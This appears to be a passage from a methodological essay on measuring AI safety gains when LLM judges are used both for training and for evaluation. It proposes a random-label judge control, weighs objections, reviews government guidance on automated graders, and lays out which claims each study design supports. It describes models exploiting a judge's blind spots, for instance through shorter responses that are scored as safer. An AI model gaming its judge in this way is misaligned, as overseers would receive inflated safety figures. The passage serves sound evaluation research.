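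A judge retired from measurement can still supply rewards or choose checkpoints. Its replacement may be better. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) describes a newer classifier that agreed with HarmBench's human labels more often than HarmBench's own classifier did. Replacing the judge interrupts comparisons over time, but the developer can have both the old and new judges grade saved responses from earlier versions of the model.

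### A control with a judge that knows nothing about safety

Kriegeskorte and colleagues tested brain-imaging analyses by running them on random numbers. Developers could similarly test their own pipelines by training a model against a judge whose scores contain no information about safety. None of the studies described above has done this. Wang and colleagues came closest when they added a known mistake to a judge that otherwise worked normally.

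1. Take the response pairs that trained the real reward model, and flip a coin to decide which response in each pair counts as better. Train a new reward model on these random labels.
2. Check on responses labelled by people that the new judge gives safe and unsafe ones the same score on average.
3. Train a copy of the starting model against this judge, with the same prompts, number of steps and other settings as in the real run.
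4. Choose a checkpoint by the usual procedure, grade it with every judge in the study, and have people label a sample.

The judge's preferences must be stable, even though they're meaningless. If it gave every response a fresh random score, the model would have nothing consistent to adapt to, and the control would mainly measure luck in choosing a checkpoint.

The model's score from the coin-flip judge will probably rise, which would show how much apparent progress full judge reuse can produce when the judge measures nothing relevant. The scores from the study's real judges are more informative. Suppose the unsafe rate falls from 20% to 16% according to the measuring judge, while people find no change. Those 4 points must come from side effects of training, such as shorter or more repetitive responses, that the judge wrongly scores as safer. The developer would then have reason to doubt part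 of a gain in the real run.

The developer couldn't just subtract 4 points from the real gain, though. A real safety judge leads the model toward that judge's blind spots, which a coin-flip judge wouldn't do, so finding no gain in the control wouldn't prove that the pipeline is sound. Training on coin flips may also change the model's true safety. A model that has degenerated into nonsense gives no harmful advice, so the developer should measure helpfulness too. One set of coin flips could also happen to favor refusals, so several sets would be better. Each set requires another training run, but using a smaller model could reduce the compute needed.

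### Objections to keeping the judges separate

A separate judge may be less accurate than the training judge. In tests by RAND, automated graders had average errors of between 9 and 25 percentage points. But a less accurate judge can still measure change better if its error rates stay the same. In the 1,000-response example, suppose a separate judge catches 70% of unsafe responses both before and after training and raises no false alarms. It would understate both unsafe rates, reporting a fall from 14% to about 5.5% when the true rate fell from 20% to 7.9%. Its estimate of the relative reduction would still be 61%, close to the true 60%, whereas the training judge reported 95%.

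Mahmoud and colleagues got a better model by training with a strong judge than with a weak one, so reserving the strongest judge for measurement could make the released model less safe. If the developer has only one good judge, it seems right to use it for training and spend more on human labels, because a safer model matters more than a precise score. But the developer then has to make a weaker claim about the result.

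Indirect feedback is the hardest problem to prevent. Developers read reports, talk to colleagues and remember which kinds of response the measuring judge disliked, so separation will weaken over time even if nobody breaks a rule. The benchmark studies suggest that information leaks slowly through overall scores, which is a reason to replace judges regularly rather than give up on separation.

### Official guidance on automated graders

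Governments have begun to publish advice on automated grading, but it covers only part of this problem. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published guidance for evaluators. It advises them to compare judges' verdicts with human verdicts on a representative sample, consider using several judges, and keep the judges' logs. It also says they should never tune their prompts or settings on the data they use for final results, and calls such tuning "one of the most common and consequential mistakes".

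The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes tests of safeguards and of how models tend to behave, and most of the safety tests discussed here are of those kinds. It also doesn't address judges that helped train the model. A developer could use separate prompts and check the judge on a sample of the starting model's responses, yet still report the incorrect rate of 0.9% in the invented example.

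The network drew on a draft from NIST. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on that draft until March 31, 2026, and describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary.

*LLM judges on trial*, from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a statistical framework that assesses a judge while also answering the main research question. The framework models each score as depending on the grader and the response, including which model wrote it. A developer with human scores from before and after training could use it to test whether the judge had become more lenient toward the trained model.

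### What a study can claim without full separation

Many teams can't afford the whole protocol. They can still publish useful results if they limit their claims to what their design supports:

| What the study did | What it may claim | What it may not claim |
|---|---|---|
| Used the training judge and the training prompts | The model scores higher with this judge on these prompts | Any gain on new prompts |
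| Used the training judge on fresh prompts | The model scores higher with this judge on requests of this kind | The model is safer by the same amount |
| Used a related judge, or another judge with the same rubric, on fresh prompts | The gain also appears with that judge | The judges confirm the result independently |
| Used unrelated judges with separate instructions, kept out of development, on fresh prompts | The model is probably safer | An exact unsafe rate |
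| Had people label random outputs of the trained model only | An estimated unsafe rate, with an interval | The size of the improvement |
| Had people label random outputs from before and after training | An estimated improvement, with an interval | Anything about harms that the raters overlook |
| Followed the full protocol | The planned claim, with an interval and every judge's scores | The same result for other kinds of request or later versions |

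A study that reused its training judge throughout can still support either of the claims based on human labels if the responses were saved. People can label a random sample of them months later, even if nobody planned for this before training.
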